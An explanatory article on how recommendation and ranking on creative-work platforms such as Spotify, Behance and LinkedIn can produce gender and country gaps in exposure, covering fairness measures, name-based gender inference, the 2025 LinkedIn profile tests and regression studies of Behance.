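# Gender and Country Bias in How Creative-Work Platforms Recommend and Rank Work

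## How creative-work platforms distribute attention

Creative-work platforms are online services where people publish designs, music, photographs or writing and find other people's work. Dribbble and Adobe's Behance host designers' portfolios, while Spotify and Deezer stream music. Each has far more work than anyone could go through, so software and editors choose what visitors see first. Those choices affect the commissions, royalties and reputations of creators, the people or groups whose work a platform shows.

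Exposure is the chance of being seen that a work gets from its position in a list, feed or playlist, while attention is how audiences respond, counted in views, likes, streams or followers. The first song on a big playlist gets a lot of exposure, but it gets little attention if listeners skip it. Exposure or attention may differ between women and men, or between creators from different countries, and it is hard to work out how much of the difference the platform itself produces.

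Few outside researchers can observe a live ranking system, so most count outcomes or run algorithms on stored data. The companies' own guides help explain the stages in between, though they list the inputs to a ranking without giving their weights.

### One release, from upload to audience

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Reykjavík records her first post-punk single, puts it on Spotify and posts the sleeve design on Behance. She has a few dozen followers on each platform.

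Before a platform ranks her work, the work must be eligible to appear at all. According to Behance's *I published my project but I can’t find my project in Search*, only public projects appear in search, and visitors who have logged out or turned on Safe Browsing see nothing marked as adult content. A nude on the sleeve could therefore hide her project from those visitors. If people mark women's bodies as adult more readily than men's, the filter hides more work by whichever gender draws women's bodies more often, even though it doesn't use the artist's gender.

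In 2026, Spotify added a stricter filter for profiles whose public identity appears to be a photorealistic, AI-generated person. Carman (2026) reported the plan on 11 August in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*. Spotify puts an "AI Persona" badge on these profiles and, by default, leaves them out of every editorial and algorithmic recommendation, except for listeners who follow such profiles. Artists can declare the status themselves. Spotify's reviewers also apply the badge, starting with profiles above certain audience thresholds, and artists can appeal. Because the badge concerns only the identity on the profile, a real singer who uses AI tools in the studio does not get one.

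By 20 October Spotify had labelled thousands of profiles and removed more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). It identifies such tracks using several signals, including upload patterns, metadata and listener engagement. Unknown artists have little engagement to show that their tracks are legitimate. If newcomers from some countries have smaller audiences or patchier metadata, Spotify could wrongly flag their tracks more often. This is only a possibility, because the announcements give no error rates by country or gender.

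The platform next selects candidates, using quick methods to nominate a shortlist because scoring every track for every listener would take too long. *Gryphon* (Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service with tens of millions of items. More than 15 separate programs nominated 10,000 candidates per request, and a pre-ranking model cut these to 3,000 for the final ranker. Fewer than one item in a thousand was therefore considered for each request, and even a fair final ranker cannot recommend a song that was never nominated. In a seven-day live test, a single model that supplied 1,000 candidates replaced the nomination programs and the pre-ranking model without a significant change in listening time. The published results cover listening time, active users and unfinished tracks, but not whether the smaller pool moved exposure from one group of creators to another.

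Platforms separate the stages partly for convenience. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model for Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, that handles candidate selection, pre-ranking and ranking together.

Searches for work from small countries can also return too few candidates. *Melo* (2026), a paper on a music recommendation agent in commercial use, includes the log of a request for "niche Icelandic post-punk". The search returned three candidates. The agent treated this as too few and proposed widening the region to the Nordic countries and the genre to alternative rock. Although the system reads a region tag and the listener had asked for Iceland, most places in the widened list would probably go to artists from elsewhere.

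The platform then ranks the candidates for each listener. According to Spotify's guide to its recommendations, the most important input is the listener's "taste profile", a record of what they have searched for, played, skipped and saved. Spotify also uses the listener's rough location, language, age and follows, the general behaviour of users, and features of the content such as genre and release date. The guide doesn't list the artist's gender or country as inputs, but a listener's language and location can act as proxies for the artist's country, and genre can act as a proxy for gender wherever men and women work in different genres. Under Discovery Mode, an artist or label can also accept a commission on some streams in return for a better chance of being recommended, which favours those who can afford the commission.

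Editors work alongside the software. Spotify's editors place songs in playlists by hand, and Behance's curators mark favourite projects as "Featured". Editors see a name and often a photograph, so they can consciously favour or disfavour people because of their gender or country. They can also do this without realising it. If an editor looks for new music among songs that are already rising in the data, any bias that helped those songs rise also affects the editor's choices.

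Language and location affect who appears in search results. Behance matches the searcher's words against a project's title, tags and creative fields and the creator's name, but not against the description. It orders the results mainly by closeness of match, appreciations (Behance's likes) over the past month, and freshness. The help page describes matching words and doesn't mention translation, so an album cover with an Icelandic title and Icelandic tags will not match a search for "album cover". Clients can also filter by location, which helps creators in Iceland when a client wants someone there and hurts them when the client filters for another place.

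Finally, followers affect how much attention a project gets. Behance's *For You Feed* mixes new projects from people a member follows with machine-learned recommendations and featured work. When a member appreciates a project, Behance notifies that member's followers. Behance advises creators to share new work with their followers, especially in the first few weeks, because appreciations raise its place in search. A large following therefore helps a project in both the feed and search. People also tend to follow others like themselves, a pattern called homophily. In a profession where most members are men who mostly follow men, a woman's early appreciations come from a smaller pool of people.

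### Recommending from other people's choices

Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which recommends items from patterns in what many users have chosen, without examining the items themselves. An example with four listeners and four songs shows how it works. Song D is the single from Reykjavík, and Mei is one of the few dozen followers.

| | Song A | Song B | Song C | Song D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
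| Ines | played | played | | |
| Jonas | played | played | played | |
| Kofi | played | | played | |
| Mei | played | | | played |

A simple method for recommending a song to Ines scores each song she has not played. For each person who has played the song, it counts the songs that person shares with Ines, then adds up the counts. Jonas shares two songs with Ines, and Kofi and Mei share one each. Song C, which Jonas and Kofi have played, scores 2 + 1 = 3, and song D, which only Mei has played, scores 1, so the method recommends song C. It recommends song B to Kofi and ranks song D first only for Jonas, who has already played every other song.

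The table has no column for gender or country, and the method does not use the sound of the songs. Song D ranks lower because it has only one listener. A newly uploaded fifth song would score zero for every user because no one has listened to it yet.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* that most large platforms have moved playlist recommendation from collaborative filtering to deep-learning models that account for the order of songs. These models still train on people's past choices, so a song with little history remains at a disadvantage.

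### How a small lead grows

Position bias is the tendency of people to look at and choose items near the top of a list, whatever their quality. Researchers can isolate it by shuffling the list. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) did this on a live system that delivered ten million recommendations of related articles, some in the computed order and some in random order. In the digital library Sowiport, readers clicked the top recommendation 0.189% of the time, 53% more than the 0.123% expected without the bias. The size of the effect may differ for a music playlist or a grid of images, since the study measured readers of research papers.

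*The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* models Music Lab, an experimental website where visitors could play and download unknown songs. In the model, each list position has its own visibility, and each song has an appeal and a quality. Appeal is how strongly the song's name and its band's name attract visitors before they listen. Quality is the chance that someone who listens to the song then downloads it. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* found that appeal and quality were independent in the Music Lab data. So if a woman's name or a foreign one puts some visitors off, the song can lose them before they hear it.

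Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show already popular items more often than users' own histories warrant. In *Unfair Exposure of Artists in Music Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mansoury (2020) sorted the artists in a sample of listening histories from the music site Last.fm into 389 mainstream, 7,292 middling and 345,124 niche ones. The mainstream artists, about one in 900, received more than 30% of all plays. The researchers ran several standard recommendation algorithms on these histories. All except one that recommended at random over-promoted the mainstream artists and under-represented the other two groups. The researchers call only this over-promotion unfair, not the uneven listening it started from. If women are scarcer among the mainstream artists than among the rest, the algorithms' amplification lowers their exposure.

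That simulation used textbook methods, and commercial services may behave differently. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) found popularity bias in models trained for the study. But when it tested Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music with simulated users, it found no evidence that any group got recommendations more popular than the music they started from. YouTube Music came closest to an exception. For users with less mainstream taste, its recommendations averaged 58.0 on Spotify's popularity score, compared with 52.8 for the music they started from, but chance could explain the gap.

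A feedback loop links these tendencies, because recommendations shape choices and those choices train the next recommendations. Spotify's *Humans + Machines* reports that listening, skipping and saving on its playlists help to train the recommendation engine. In the earlier table, songs B and C tied for Mei at 2 points each. If Ines plays song C, as recommended, C leads by 3 to 2. For Kofi, song B rises from 3 points to 4, while song D stays at 1. Song B gains that point because Ines now resembles Kofi more, although nobody new has played it.

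An experiment with real people provides evidence that such loops matter. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 participants in Music Lab download songs with or without knowing what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did poorly, but quality only partly determined the outcome. Such a loop should not by itself produce a lasting gap between groups, because it magnifies lucky starts for men and women alike, and over thousands of songs the luck should roughly even out. A lasting gap requires one group to start with an advantage, such as larger followings for men or a larger home audience for Americans.

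### How concentrated exposure can become

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner took a public version of a model that Deezer had deployed, trained it on playlists by American Spotify users from 2010 to 2017, and used it to continue 10,000 unseen playlists. Ten per cent of artists received 80% of the recommendations, and the Gini coefficient across artists was 0.87.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1. It is calculated from a curve showing the share of all recommendations that go to the bottom 10%, 20% and so on of artists, ranked from least to most recommended. The curve is a straight diagonal when shares are equal and falls below it when they are not. The coefficient is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. Zero means equal shares, and a value close to 1 means that almost everything goes to one artist. If the top tenth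 split their 80% evenly and everyone else split the remaining 20% evenly, the coefficient would be 0.70. The actual 0.87 implies steep inequality within those groups as well, and many artists in the simulation received few recommendations or none.

Part of this concentration came from the playlists, in which close to half of the tracks appeared only once. The model increased it by recommending songs that were common in the training playlists about 1.8 times as often as their frequency there would suggest. These figures don't show who is in the favoured tenth, since there could be perfect parity between women and men at a coefficient of 0.87, or a large gap at a much lower one.

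### Unfair to whom, and from what source?

Both audiences and creators complain about recommenders. Audience-side fairness means that different groups of users get equally good recommendations. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that people with little interest in popular content receive less accurate recommendations, and that algorithms could amplify popularity bias for female users. Creator-side fairness means that the people who made the work get a fair share of exposure or attention. A service could be fair to its audience but not to creators if it pleased women and men equally well while recommending almost only work by men.

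Fairness to creators can be defined in more than one way. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) uses individual fairness, under which creators of similar quality should receive similar engagement. Studies of gender and country mostly compare groups instead, so they don't have to measure quality. That looks prudent, since Music Lab showed that success is a poor measure of quality. The drawback is that a gap between groups can have at least four sources, only one of which is the platform.

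Gaps in attention can come from supply, taste, networks or the platform itself. If women upload a fifth of the songs in a genre, a recommender that picked songs at random would give them about a fifth of the recommendations. Taste is what audiences would choose if every work had the same chance of being seen, and it may include prejudice as well as preference. Networks create a gap when one group has more followers or better-placed ones. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's simulation shows how much placement can matter. When fans who controlled as few as 60 playlists inserted a new song right after rarely used tracks, the song's share of recommendations was up to 25 times its share of the training playlists. The same song at a fixed position in each playlist got almost no recommendations. The platform's own contribution is the gap that its filters, rankings and editors add when supply, taste and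 networks are equal.

Supply, listener taste and the platform's own effect are seldom separate, because the feedback loop between recommendations and listening mixes them. Creators whom nobody sees may stop uploading, which reduces supply, and listeners grow fond of what they hear often. The result of a bias measurement therefore depends heavily on the comparison share, which is the baseline a researcher uses to judge a group's exposure. Using the group's share of the catalogue attributes listeners' real preferences to the platform, while using its share of last year's plays counts the effect of last year's recommendations as listener taste.

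## Measuring whether attention is shared fairly

To judge whether a ranking treats a group fairly, such as women or creators from one country, a researcher compares the exposure the group received with the exposure it should have received. The exposure it received is simple to calculate, but the exposure it should have received depends on a judgement about what the group deserves, and much of the disagreement over fair ranking is about that judgement.

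### From places in a list to exposure

Because of position bias, a place near the top of a list is worth more than one near the bottom, so researchers give each place a weight. A common choice is 1/log₂(1 + rank), which comes from discounted cumulative gain, a standard score for the quality of search results. The first place gets a weight of 1, the second 0.631, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.289. A group's exposure is the sum of the weights of its places. Its share is that exposure divided by the sum of all the weights in the list, which is 4.544 for ten places.

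Suppose women made three of the ten songs in a playlist. If those songs are at ranks 7, 9 and 10, their weights are 0.333, 0.301 and 0.289, which add up to 0.923. Women then hold 30% of the places but get about 20% of the exposure. If the same songs move to ranks 2, 5 and 8, their weights add up to 1.333 and women get about 29% of the exposure, although they still hold 30% of the places.

The weights are an assumption about how people look at lists. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, tried a steeper set, in which each place gets half the weight of the one above it and places below the fifth get nothing. With those weights, women have no exposure in the first playlist and still have 29% in the second. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use the logarithmic weights but note that the real weights can be measured with an experiment on the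 live system. Outside researchers can rarely run such an experiment.

Attention is even harder to measure in grids of images. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items which stand out visually draw more attention than their position predicts. A striking cover halfway down a page of Behance projects may therefore get more exposure than a formula based on rank would estimate.

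### Choosing a comparison share

Whether 20% of the exposure is too little for the women in the first playlist depends on the share it is compared with. The figures below are invented. For the last row, the recommender's estimates of each song's relevance to the listener fall in equal steps from 0.80 for the first song to 0.62 for the tenth.

| Comparison share | Women's share | Verdict on 20% of exposure |
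|---|---|---|
| Songs in the whole catalogue | 30% | 10 points too low |
| Candidates on this listener's shortlist | 20% | about right |
| The listener's past plays | 12% | 8 points too high |
| Estimated merit of the ten songs | 27% | 7 points too low |

Comparing recommendations with the catalogue counts the effect of the listener's taste as platform bias. Comparing them with the listener's past plays shows whether the recommender departs from the listener's habits (researchers call a close match calibration), but earlier recommendations have already influenced those plays. Comparing them with the candidate songs tests only the final ranking, so it misses any women's songs that an earlier stage dropped. Women's share of the catalogue also depends on whether we count artists or songs, since women could be 30% of the artists but a smaller share of the songs if men release more songs each.

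The choice of baseline also matters when comparing countries. *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of online courses, more than 40% of which were taught by American teachers. Teachers from 73 other countries taught the rest, which the recommender rarely suggested and students rarely enrolled in. Those teachers got far too little exposure for their share of the catalogue, but they may have got about as much as past enrolments would predict.

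In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) use "bias" for a systematic deviation from some target, which is a matter of fact once someone has chosen the target, and "fairness" for the moral or legal question. By this definition, the list is biased against women if the target is the catalogue or estimated merit, biased in their favour if it is past plays, and roughly unbiased if it is the shortlist. The table can't show which target is fair.

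### Equal exposure, or exposure in proportion to merit

Singh and Joachims illustrate the problem with six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of employers who run the search would find that applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts all the men first. The average difference in relevance is 0.03, yet the women get about 45% less exposure. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at 30%, but its own weights give 45%, which also fits the ratio of about 1.75 that it reports later.)

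One remedy is equal exposure, which requires the average exposure per applicant to be the same for both groups. A single order rarely achieves this exactly, so the algorithm shows different orders to different employers, with probabilities that make the group averages equal. Two orders are enough for the six applicants, and the list's usefulness to employers, measured by discounted cumulative gain, falls by only about 0.4%.

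The loss is small because the applicants are so alike. But equal exposure ignores relevance. Singh and Joachims point out that it would produce the same mix of men and women even if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Roughly every second place would then go to someone hardly any employer wanted.

Their second criterion therefore brings merit in. It requires each group's average exposure, divided by its average merit, to come out the same:

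exposure of women / merit of women = exposure of men / merit of men

In the playlist with women at ranks 7, 9 and 10, men get about 47% more exposure per unit of estimated merit than women, so the list fails this criterion. A third criterion applies the same idea to expected clicks, which depend on both exposure and relevance, so it covers attention as well as exposure.

A platform can give two groups both equal exposure and exposure in proportion to merit only if the groups have the same average merit. Otherwise it has to choose. Singh and Joachims found this conflict in stored ratings of news articles from two sources. Sorting by relevance put the second source's first article in fifth place. Equal exposure required moving that source up to first or second place, while the original order was already almost fair under the merit criterion. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness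 at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues (2023) also give mutually incompatible definitions of fairness as one reason it is hard to put into practice at the company.

### Sharing attention over many lists

Biega and colleagues measure fairness across the many lists a platform produces. No single list can give everyone attention in proportion to merit, because two equally good songs can't both come first. Over a series of lists, however, a song that got too little attention in one can rank higher in a later one. Biega and colleagues therefore add up each creator's attention and merit across the series, and their criterion requires the ratio of total attention to total merit to be the same for everyone.

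One way to measure unfairness is to add up the absolute differences between each creator's total attention and total merit. For example, a feed might list ten equally good songs by different creators, with the top song getting all the attention. If attention and merit each add up to 1 per list, every song has a merit of 0.1. The top song gets 0.9 more attention than it merits and the other nine each get 0.1 less, so the unfairness after one list is 1.8. After ten lists, it reaches 18 if the order never changes, but returns to zero if each song has had one turn at the top.

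If every individual creator gets attention in proportion to merit, as this criterion requires, then so does every group, such as women or Icelanders. The reverse does not hold, because women as a group could get their fair share of attention while one woman received nearly all of it.

Biega and colleagues tested a re-ranking method on invented data and on stored ratings for Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong. They assumed how much attention each position gets, and no real visitor saw the reordered lists. When the method could reorder freely, it kept unfairness on the Airbnb data from building up over some 20,000 lists. Other versions had to keep a set fraction of the original list's quality. These could still swap Airbnb listings, because many had similar ratings and swapping them lowered quality little. But when merit fell exponentially down the list and the top position got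 all the attention, requiring even half of the original quality ruled out every change.

Compensation also depends on how often a person appears in the ranked lists. In data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, each author appeared in few lists, so compensation took longer. A new musician whose songs seldom reach the shortlist would probably have the same difficulty.

### When merit scores contain past bias

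Any fairness criterion based on merit inherits the biases in the merit score. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the men's tiny advantage in the job example could come from 3% of employers being biased, but they set that problem aside. The score is the share of employers who find an applicant relevant, so prejudice against women lowers their scores. The women would then get slightly less exposure than the men, and this would still count as fair under the criterion.

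Past exposure can also distort the score through the feedback loop. Some methods correct part of this by giving more weight to a click in a position few people look at, such as tenth place, than to a click at the top. Singh and Joachims cite work showing that such corrections can produce unbiased rankings from biased clicks. These methods correct for a song's position, but not for people who saw the song and passed over it because of the singer's name.

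Appeal and quality were independent in the Music Lab data, so it matters which signal a merit score is trained on. A score trained on the first click would reflect reactions to the name, while one trained on what people do after listening should reflect them less.

Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention regardless of score when someone suspects a ranking is biased but can't confidently correct it. Ignoring the scores removes their bias but also discards any accurate information they contain. An outcome test instead compares how women's and men's songs perform once someone has selected them.

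### What a single score can hide

Researchers have proposed many formulas for turning such criteria into one number, and some are flawed. Rampisela's doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025), examined measures calculated from stored data, most of them designed for individual items rather than groups. Many had come into use without anyone working out which recommendations would score best or worst.

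Some of the measures are undefined in certain cases because the formula divides by zero. Others can't reach their theoretical best or worst score. For example, a service with a million songs and only 100,000 places in all its lists can't give every song the same exposure, so its most even recommendations would still fall short of a perfect score. Rampisela also found a measure that is insensitive to quantity and another that can rate recommendations as fair regardless of what they contain. The thesis corrects several of these faults and classifies others as unresolvable. A fairness score of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scores were possible.

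Group comparisons can fail in the same way. With the steep weights that ignore everything below fifth place, the women at ranks 7, 9 and 10 have zero exposure. The ratio of men's exposure to women's is then undefined because it divides by zero, even though this is when the gap is largest.

A sound formula can still mislead if it looks at one characteristic at a time. Suppose a list of ten contains five women and five men, and five creators from each of two countries:

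| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 5 |
| Men | 5 | 0 |

If the women are at ranks 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, they get 49.5% of the exposure. Country B gets the same share, because these women are the only people on the list from country B. The list would pass both a gender audit and a country audit, although it contains no women from country A and no men from country B.

Ekstrand and colleagues trace this concern to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who in 1989 discussed harms that come from a combination of characteristics. For example, an employer might deny Black women promotions that both Black men and white women receive. Such harm has been hard to prove because anti-discrimination law has often considered one characteristic at a time.

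Measuring exposure for every combination of gender and country soon involves too many groups for a single list to cover. Two genders and 50 countries make 100 groups, so at least 90 are missing from any list of ten. Researchers have to add up exposure over many lists, and the estimates for small countries remain rough.

### Inferring gender from names

All these measures assume the researcher knows who belongs to which group. Country labels can be disputed, for instance when a singer was born in one country and records in another. Gender is often missing from the data, and researchers commonly infer it from first names.

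*The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) describes how tools infer gender from names. The free program gender-guesser looks up a first name in a list checked by native speakers and returns one of six answers: female, male, mostly female, mostly male, androgynous or unknown. The commercial service Genderize.io draws on more than a billion records and returns "male" or "female" with a probability. A probability near 0.5 indicates that both women and men use the name.

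These answers describe names, and a person's gender may differ from the one their name suggests. None of the six categories represents nonbinary people. The program will record a nonbinary singer called Maria as female, and "androgynous" means only that women and men use the name about equally often. Many band names and stage names also contain no first name to look up.

The tools also work much better for some countries than for others. Wang and colleagues ran gender-guesser on the names of 4.5 million scientists. It identified a gender for around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but for only about 10% of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese ones. Several other tools showed similar patterns. In many languages, the characters or pronunciation of a name indicate gender, and writing the name in the Latin alphabet removes that information.

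Some studies leave out the names they can't classify. If a music study began with 1,000 Italian and 1,000 Korean artists, these rates would leave about 900 Italians and 100 Koreans. A gender gap calculated from the remaining artists would mostly describe the Italians. A search for women disadvantaged by both gender and country would miss most of the Korean women.

Efforts to help women may pass over those whose names don't reveal their gender. A 2026 study by Wang and colleagues examined citation diversity statements, in which researchers report the estimated gender mix of the people they cite. It compared 216 papers that had such a statement with 432 similar papers that did not. Women's names made up 30.8% of citations in the first group and 23.8% in the second, while the share of men's names barely differed. In the papers with statements, the share of names without a clear gender was 8.6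 percentage points lower, and the share of Chinese names was 3.2 points lower. Because researchers chose whether to include a statement, this comparison can't show that the statements caused these differences.

Two experiments examined causes. In the first, 750 Americans each picked six scholars for a real Facebook campaign. Some then learned what percentage of their picks were women, while the others received feedback on other characteristics, and everyone picked a seventh scholar. The gender feedback raised the share who chose a Western woman from 10.8% to 21.1%. The share who chose an Asian woman rose from 8.2% to 10.8%, which could be due to chance.

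The second experiment recruited participants in China, South Korea, Italy and Germany, of whom 1,443 finished, to test whether Americans' unfamiliarity with Asian names could explain the earlier result. Among the Chinese and South Korean participants, the feedback raised the selection rate of Western women from 7.8% to 17.7%, but that of Asian women only from 8.1% to 9.0%. Unfamiliarity with Asian names is therefore an unlikely explanation. The participants chose scholars, not songs or designs, but a platform that used names to decide which women's work to promote could easily repeat the pattern.

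### The LinkedIn tests of 2025

In 2025 many people tried to measure gender bias on LinkedIn for themselves. LinkedIn is a professional network rather than a portfolio site, but its members' posts compete for places in a ranked feed. Members can see each of their posts' impressions, the number of times it appeared on someone's screen.

In one LinkedIn test, the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans and two men all posted the same text. According to TechFinitive's *Minding the LinkedIn gender gap*, the women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men had 9,400. Telford's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* reports that Gallop's post reached about 800 people, less than 1% of her followers. Both men got several thousand impressions, and one of them reached at least as many people as he had followers.

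Other members changed their own profiles and watched what happened. Hinchliffe (2025) collected some of the results in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, and the news site Sifted reported another.

| Member | What changed | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy Ferguson | name, for 24 hours | impressions up 818% | Hinchliffe |
| Rosie Taylor | gender setting only | people reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
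| Chelsea Ranger | gender setting, but not name, pronouns or photo | impressions up 914% in two weeks | Sifted |
| Megan Cornish | pronouns and wording | impressions up fourfold within a week | Telford |
| Simone Bonnett | gender, pronouns and photo | impressions up 300% | TechFinitive |
| Frank Dias | gender, from male to female | engagement fell | TechFinitive |
| Cass Cooper | profile of a white man, then of a Black man | reach fell, and fell further the second time | Telford |

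Cooper, who is Black, had suspected that the white women's results would not apply to everyone. Telford also reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found women and men who had seen no meaningful change.

LinkedIn denied the charge. Sakshi Jain, its head of responsible AI, said that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is, but use other signals, such as a member's position, industry, network and activity. Jain argued that side-by-side snapshots are unreliable, partly because the volume of posts keeps growing. Jain also said that LinkedIn had tested some of the posts and found that they drew different levels of engagement, but that gender and pronouns had not influenced their distribution. Jain does not say how many posts LinkedIn tested or how it tested them in the passage TechFinitive quotes.

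The tests can't settle the matter either, because Gallop and the men differed in many ways besides gender, including who followed them and how active those followers still were. Four accounts are too few for such differences to average out.

The people who changed their own profiles at least compared results for the same person, but those results came from different weeks. Cornish had been puzzling over falling reach for months before the test, and reach often improves after a bad spell even if the person changes nothing. LinkedIn was also changing the feed. Evans, in *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, dates a new algorithm to January 2025, and in August a LinkedIn vice president wrote that the company had recently brought large language models into the feed.

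The subject of the posts was another problem. Rachel Fairley switched to male on International Men's Day and posted about it while the topic was spreading across the site. Fairley accepted that the topic was clickbait but replied that people have to see a post before they can share it. That is true, but a popular topic can also draw the early reactions that lead a feed to show a post more widely. Striking results were also more likely to circulate than dull ones.

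Cornish changed so much at once that the result can't be attributed to any one change. ChatGPT had replaced words such as "communicator" with phrases such as "driving ethical growth". Readers may have preferred the new wording, the ranking system may have ranked it higher, or both. Taylor and Ranger ran the cleanest tests because they changed only a setting, but they still tested single accounts in unusual weeks.

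A better test would recruit several hundred LinkedIn members and randomly choose the weeks in which each member's gender was set to "male". The members would publish posts written in advance that didn't mention the experiment. To separate the ranking system's effect from the audience's, researchers would also need to know how many feeds each post entered before anyone reacted to it, which is information LinkedIn holds.

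Even this would test only the gender setting. If the setting had no effect, the system could still favour a style of writing that is more common among men, or signals such as seniority and network that reflect men's advantages elsewhere. Hinchliffe makes this point about position and network. A LinkedIn member quoted in an AFP report carried by Mathrubhumi doubted that any line of the site's code demotes women but thought that data and feedback loops could produce the same result. Years earlier, Fortune (2020) reported that LinkedIn had begun checking even apparently neutral changes, such as a new background colour, for unequal effects on different groups of users, and had found some.

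Repeating the tests now would measure a different system. According to PPC Land, LinkedIn described a rebuilt feed in March 2026 that uses one system to find posts instead of several. In November, *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on a newer model for choosing posts from people a member does not follow. The newer model relies on embeddings, lists of numbers in which a language model encodes meaning, so the wording that Cornish changed could matter more or less than it did in 2025.

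## Behance: followers and likes by gender and country

Two studies of Behance cover tens of thousands of creators, whereas the 2025 LinkedIn tests relied on a few accounts. Kim (2017), in *Creative Community Demystified*, sampled the site in November 2016 and asked who attracted followers and likes. Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2025), in *Quantifying behavior-based gender discrimination on collaborative platforms*, used the same sample to ask whether women lose attention because they are women or because they work in ways more common among women. Neither study observed which projects Behance showed to whom, so neither can isolate the effect of Behance's ranking.

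### How Behance puts work in front of people

Members who sign in to Behance first see the For You feed. Behance bases the feed's daily recommendations on the projects a member has viewed and liked, the creative fields the member chose when joining, and the galleries and design tools the member follows.

Editors' choices affect more than the For You feed. According to Behance's *Featured Projects*, the team that picks featured work reviews every published project. Behance's Discover page shows the team's picks by default, and the team also chooses the galleries for each creative field. A curator who underrated work from one country would therefore reduce that work's exposure across much of the site.

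Behance's default search order gives the most weight to recent likes from people who found the project by searching for the same term. This gives search its own small feedback loop, because a project near the top for "branding" is more likely to collect the likes that keep it there. Views and comments matter little in the default order, although visitors can choose to sort by them.

Creators can also pay for exposure through Behance Pro, which gives subscribers one "boost" a month that promotes a project in search and For You for a week. They can have the boost favour a location. If they don't choose an audience, the default depends partly on their followers and how those followers have recently responded, so an existing gap in followers may carry over into paid exposure.

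Behance works this way today, but the studies describe an older version of the site. According to Kim, members in 2016 had a private timeline that showed new work by people they followed. They could also browse a public timeline by topic, location or measures such as the number of likes.

### Who had followers in 2016

Kim collected the sample with a random walk. It started from a creator whose project had just appeared in the public timeline, then repeatedly moved to a random user who followed the current one or whom the current one followed. Each step had a 15% chance of returning to the starting creator, and after every 1,000 steps the walk restarted from another active creator. It gathered 50,000 users and 881,208 projects.

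A walk along follow links reaches well-connected people more often, so the sample probably underrepresents creators with very few followers. If many of them are women, the true gender gap is larger than in the sample. Kim drew a second sample and briefly confirmed that the main findings held.

A commercial service inferred users' gender from their first names and, if their profiles listed one, their country. Kim kept only predictions with a stated precision above 90%, or above 95% when they were based on a name alone. That left 37,777 users, 26,653 men and 11,124 women, with a median of 86 followers and a mean of about 1,300.

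Kim used negative binomial regression because the counts were so uneven. The model predicts the logarithm of the expected count, so raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the expected count is multiplied. The coefficient for being male was 0.332, which gives a factor of about 1.39. Men had on average about 39% more followers than women with the same country, main topics, and numbers of projects, views, comments, likes and followed accounts.

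| Characteristic | Followers: coefficient | Followers: ratio | Likes: coefficient | Likes: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.332 | 1.39 | 0.249 | 1.28 |
| United States | 0.422 | 1.52 | −0.103 | 0.90 |
| India | −0.675 | 0.51 | not listed | not listed |

Ten countries had their own coefficients, so each country's ratio compares its users with users from outside the ten. Dividing the American ratio by the Indian one shows that an American had about three times as many followers as an Indian creator who matched on everything else recorded. Brazilians and Egyptians also had fewer followers than the comparison group.

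The model has no term for combinations of gender and country, so it applies the same 39% lead for men to every country. It can't be used to tell whether Indian women faced a wider gap than American women.

Americans had more followers in a regression that held likes constant, and fewer likes in one that held followers constant. Having more followers per like produces both results. Suppose Americans had three followers for every two likes, while everyone else had one for one. Among people with 200 likes, Americans would have 300 followers and others would have 200. Among people with 300 followers, Americans would have 200 likes and others would have 300. The two coefficients therefore don't show whether Americans got more attention overall. Men had more followers in the first regression and more likes in the second, so a difference in followers per like can't explain both of their results.

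### Controls that can hide bias

The 1.39 may not be the full effect of being a man, because some of the differences the regression controls for may be part of the bias we are looking for.

If a woman and a man publish equally good projects and Behance shows the man's twice as often, the woman might get 1,000 views and 50 likes, and the man 2,000 views and 100 likes. Both get five likes per hundred views, so a regression that controls for views will show no gender difference in likes, even though the man has twice as many only because Behance showed his project more often.

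The error can also go the other way, making it look as if audiences favour women. If only the strongest work by women reaches 1,000 views, that work will be better on average than men's work with the same number of views, and it may get more likes per view. Kim's follower model controls for views, comments and likes. Bias could have affected all three, so the true effect of gender could be larger or smaller than 1.39.

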